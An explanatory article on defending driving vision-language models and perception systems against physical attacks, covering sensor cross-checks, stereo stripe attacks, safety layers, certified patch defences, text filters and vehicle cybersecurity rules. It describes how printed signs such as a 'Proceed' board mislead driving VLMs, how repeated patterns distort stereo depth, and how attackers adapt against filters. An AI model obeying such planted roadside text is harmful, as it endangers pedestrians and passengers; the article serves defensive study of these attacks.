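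Researchers have tested consistency over time more, at least in conventional systems. They have found sign memory in commercial cars, and the Irvine team's simulations showed that tracking stops ordinary stop-sign attacks but often fails once the attacker adapts to the braking distance. For driving VLMs, the only evidence is indirect, and it suggests that voting over a few frames wouldn't be enough.

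### Lidar, radar and the problem with stripes

A lidar measures how long a laser pulse takes to return, so if a patch makes a VLM overlook a pedestrian, the lidar still registers a solid object on the crossing. Radar detects objects with radio waves and also measures their speed.

Neither sensor can read text, though. A lidar detects a fake stop sign as a flat board on a pole, just like a real one. The cross-check therefore protects against attacks that hide an object but does almost nothing against a sign with false words. It helps partly against CHAI's "Proceed" sign, because the lidar can detect someone in the way even though it can't read the sign.

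The protection also depends on where the comparison takes place. Waymo's fast encoder processes data from three types of sensor separately from the VLM. Li Auto combines camera and lidar data in one encoder, which may improve the model's perception of the street but leaves no independent check if that encoder makes an error.

An attacker can also fool several sensors at once. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao, Wang and colleagues shaped a 3D object so that systems combining the two sensors failed to detect it. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, and in simulation an industry-grade driving system crashed into the object in every run. The target was a conventional system, and making an object with a precise shape takes more work than printing a poster.

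Some cars estimate distance with two cameras instead. A stereo system finds the same point in the left and right images and measures how far it has shifted. With focal length $f$ in pixels and a distance $B$ between the cameras, a shift of $d$ pixels means that the point is at a depth of

$$Z=\frac{fB}{d}$$

To find $d$, the software compares small areas of the two images and picks the shift with the lowest mismatch, or cost, $C$. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains why repeated patterns confuse this search. If a pattern repeats every $s$ pixels, then

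$$C(x,d)\approx C(x,d+ns)$$

for any whole number $n$. One stripe matches the next as well as it matches itself, so several depths look equally plausible.

If a second camera sits 30 cm beside the 1,920-pixel camera with a 60-degree view from the earlier examples, an object 20 m away shifts by about 25 pixels between the two images. If stripes on the object repeat every 10 pixels and the software matches a stripe to the one next to it, it puts the object at 14 m or 33 m. The first error could make the car brake for no reason, and the second could make it brake too late.

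University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. Sara Rampazzi's team, working with two Japanese universities, projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system of the car behind underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Rampazzi points out that a striped fence can have the same effect without an attacker.

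The size of pattern needed is less clear. The Florida team found that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough. In *DepthVanish*, a small patch with a simple repeated pattern had almost no effect. The stereo model estimated its distance as 7.1 m when it was 7 m, so the researchers looked for more complex structures. The two results may differ because of the stereo systems, patterns or positions tested. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covered whole objects in optimised textures, and in one simulated scene a person covered in one blended into the background of the depth map. Its attack transferred less well to RAFT-Stereo, a model that refines its depth estimate repeatedly.

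The Florida team also built two defences. One is a software change for conventional algorithms that recognises a repeated pattern and stops the system from choosing a wrong match. The other modifies AI models to respond differently to such patterns. The team tested the approach in simulation and with a real vehicle on a closed site, but the university's announcement reports no success rates and no test against an attacker who knew about the fix.

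None of this involved a VLM, but a carmaker might use stereo depth to check a VLM's output. Both depend on camera images, so one printed object could in principle mislead both, whereas lidar and radar measure distance without camera images.

### Checking the path before the car follows it

A safety layer that can detect a dangerous plan doesn't need to identify what caused the model's error. Waymo uses a separate on-board system to check every path its driving model proposes. The later Waymo article describes this system as an AI-based layer that applies limits from physics and traffic law and can block a path that risks a collision. NVIDIA pairs the network that contains Alpamayo with a safety-certified perception and planning system. Wayve's published diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people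 think* reports finding no details of how it works.

Companies disagree about how much protection a car needs beyond an end-to-end driving model. A Waymo executive told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that pure end-to-end systems don't meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Tesla, Wayve and the Canadian company Waabi are pursuing such systems. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, and none of the companies has published results from an attack on its safety layer.

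Suppose a printed sign makes the VLM produce a dangerous plan on 80% of approaches, and the safety layer misses one dangerous plan in 100. If the two failures are independent, the car carries out a dangerous plan on 0.8% of approaches. If the safety layer gets its list of obstacles from the same encoder that the sign disrupted, it may miss far more than one in 100, and most of the protection could be lost. A separate encoder with lidar, as in Waymo's design, makes independence more plausible.

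Even a perfect collision check would miss some attacks, because a path that ends in a stop, or turns away from a road falsely shown as closed, is physically possible and usually legal. The GPS-route rules in the simulated driving agents described earlier had a similar gap, even though nobody had designed the patches to defeat them.

Safety layers therefore protect best against the attacks that would cause the most direct harm, such as making a car drive at a pedestrian, and much less against those that make it stop or detour unnecessarily.

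### Defences that work on the image or the model

Patch detectors look for areas with unnatural texture and blank or smooth them before the model receives the image. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) found that most such filters of the time were easy to break once the attacker had access to them and optimised against them. For example, an attacker can add a loss term that penalises whatever the filter looks for. Printed words are also unlikely to trigger a patch detector, because normal letters are not an unnatural texture.

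Certified defences can prove that no patch below a certain size will change the answer, however an attacker designs it. PatchCleanser, by Xiang and colleagues (2021), moves a mask big enough to hide the patch across the image and classifies each masked copy. At least one mask must hide the patch completely. If the answers disagree, the program adds a second mask to find the stable answer. For some images, the classifier gives the right label under every possible pair of masks, so no patch of that size can change the result, wherever it is placed.

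On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean images correctly. For 62.1% of images, it guaranteed the right answer against any square patch covering 2% of the pixels. The guarantee holds even if attackers know everything about the defence and adapt their patch to it.

There are two problems with using it in a driving VLM, and the first is time. If the method needs 36 masked copies and a VLM takes two seconds for each, one decision takes 72 seconds. Waymo-style hints could perhaps arrive a little late, but not by more than a minute.

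The other, more basic obstacle is that the proof requires the right answer to stay the same when a mask hides any small part of the picture. A stop sign usually fills less than 1% of the frame, so one of the masks would cover it entirely. The right answer would then change from "stop" to "drive on", and the guarantee would fail for that scene. A car that no small region could influence would also ignore road signs, unless it could use a map or some other cue to know when to stop. Burbano and colleagues suggest extending provable defences to printed text, since the text also fills only part of the image, but they didn't test this, and the same difficulty would arise.

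Adversarial training changes the model instead. During training, a program attacks each image and the model learns to answer correctly anyway:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximization finds the most harmful change within the perturbation budget, and the outer minimization adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to withstand it. Madry and colleagues trained a classifier of small images this way in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, and 45.8% after an attacker with full access to the model changed pixel values by up to 8 brightness levels. An undefended classifier would have got almost none of the attacked images right.

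That attacker did adapt, by optimising against the trained model. But the test used faint noise over the whole image, and resistance to such noise doesn't guarantee resistance to a bold patch or a sentence on a board. Burbano and colleagues left adversarial training against CHAI for future work.

### Filtering words, and the road worker's sign

*QuISE* describes a filter for misleading text. The filter works with closed models and needs no retraining. It finds text in the image that is likely to affect the answer to the current question, then makes copies of the image, replacing that text with words unrelated to the question or the picture. If the model gives the same answer for the copies, the answer probably comes from the scene, not the text.

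In tests on four VLMs, the method corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the answers that misleading text had spoiled and damaged 0.5% to 1.1% of the good ones. If it did equally well against CHAI's printed sign on the obstacle robot, it would cut the attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 88% to between 22% and 28%. This estimate is optimistic, because an attacker who knew about the method could look for text that it fails to find, and because the published rates come from general benchmarks of misleading text.

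The low harm rate might not hold in traffic either. The text added in those benchmarks is meant to mislead, so removing it is nearly always right. On a street, a "Road Closed" sign affects the answer to "what should the car do?" because it is relevant, and a filter that replaces influential text would remove that warning too.

Burbano and colleagues consider this the central difficulty. A car could ignore all text that isn't on a recognised official sign, but then it would also ignore a road worker holding up a handwritten board because a sinkhole has just opened. Their other example of a naive defence is authentication, where the car obeys only people it can identify. A smart speaker can learn the voices of one household, but on a public street anyone may have a good reason to give a car an instruction, and there is no list of those people. Burbano and colleagues add that automated cars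 already struggle with flaggers, the workers who direct traffic around roadworks, and cite a January 2025 report of a Waymo taxi confused by a construction worker's hand signals.

Genuine signs are also far more common than attacks. If 999 of every 1,000 unfamiliar signs are genuine, a car that ignores them all makes 999 mistakes to avoid one. That one mistake could be much worse than the others, so the count alone doesn't show that reading signs is safer, but it does explain why carmakers are unlikely to turn sign reading off.

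They reply that the car should judge whether an instruction is appropriate, given the car's physical situation, surroundings and task. The source of the instruction then matters less than the effect of following it. For example, "Proceed" is inappropriate when a person is on the crossing, no matter who is holding the sign.

One simple version would let written words make the car more cautious but never less. The car would stop for a handwritten "Stop" but would not treat "Proceed" or "Safe to go" as evidence that the way is clear. That rule would have prevented the worst of CHAI's driving results. Someone could still stop the car with a cardboard sign, although a person can already do that by standing in the road.

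The rule also fails in some of the situations companies wanted a VLM for. A flagger may wave cars into the oncoming lane, and a police officer may direct them through a red light. In both cases the car has to follow a person's instruction to do something that would normally be wrong. Waymo gives an officer's hand signals at a crash scene as an example of what its VLM is for, and says the car has to understand them in context. Cones, a lane closure and a parked police car all make the instruction more believable. Having to fake them makes an attack only somewhat harder, since anyone can buy cones and a reflective vest.

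Lidar and a safety layer can reduce the number of doubtful cases. For example, if a flagger directs a car into the oncoming lane, the car can wait until its sensors find the lane empty. In the remaining doubtful cases, a supervised car can hand the decision to its driver, and a robotaxi can stop and ask a remote operator. Either would add delay, which an attacker could exploit by creating doubtful cases on purpose.

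The three-call method of Chang and colleagues, described earlier, is the closest to a measured result for judging instructions, but its results come from picture editing and household robots. Judging instructions in traffic remains mostly a proposal.

### What the rules require

Three documents set most of the international framework, and none of them contains a pass mark for resisting patches or misleading words.

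UN Regulation No. 155 is the only one of the three that is itself law. It has covered all new cars in the European Union since July 2024. The regulation requires carmakers to have an approved system for managing cybersecurity, assess the risks to each type of vehicle, take proportionate measures to reduce them, and test that those measures work. Carmakers must also watch for attacks after the cars are sold and report to the authorities at least once a year.

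An annex to the regulation lists threats that every risk assessment has to consider. Most of them concern servers, wireless messages, software updates and access to the car's data. The closest entries to a printed attack are false data received by the vehicle and interference with its sensors. The regulation also requires carmakers to consider any other relevant risk, so they must still assess printed attacks even though the annex doesn't list them. But the omission makes it easier for carmakers to give these attacks little attention.

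The regulation doesn't apply in every country where cars with driving VLMs are on the road. The United States hasn't adopted it, so it doesn't cover Waymo's and Tesla's cars there. China, the home market of Li Auto and XPENG, has its own mandatory standard, GB 44495, which has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026.

ISO/SAE 21434 is a standard for the engineering work behind such an assessment. The carmaker identifies what an attacker could damage, describes how the attack would proceed, rates its impact and feasibility, and decides what to do about the risk. One method rates feasibility by the time, expertise, knowledge of the system, opportunity and equipment that an attack needs. On that scale, an attack with a handwritten sign is easy, while one that needs an optimised patch for an unknown model is much harder.

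Another method in the standard rates an attack's feasibility by how the attacker reaches the car. Network attacks rank as the most feasible. Attacks that need physical access rank as the least, on the assumption that the attacker has to reach each vehicle individually. An engineer who classed a poster as a physical attack would underrate its feasibility, because a poster needs no contact with the car and can affect every vehicle that passes.

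ISO 21448 covers cars that are dangerous even though nothing has broken, for example because a camera misreads an unusual scene. It requires carmakers to look for situations that could cause this, including ones they don't yet know about, and to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats. It therefore covers a striped fence that confuses a stereo camera, or an ordinary advert that a car reads as a speed limit, but ISO/SAE 21434 applies if someone put the stripes or numbers there to mislead the car. In many companies different teams handle accidental and deliberate cases, although a fix like the Florida team's would help with both.
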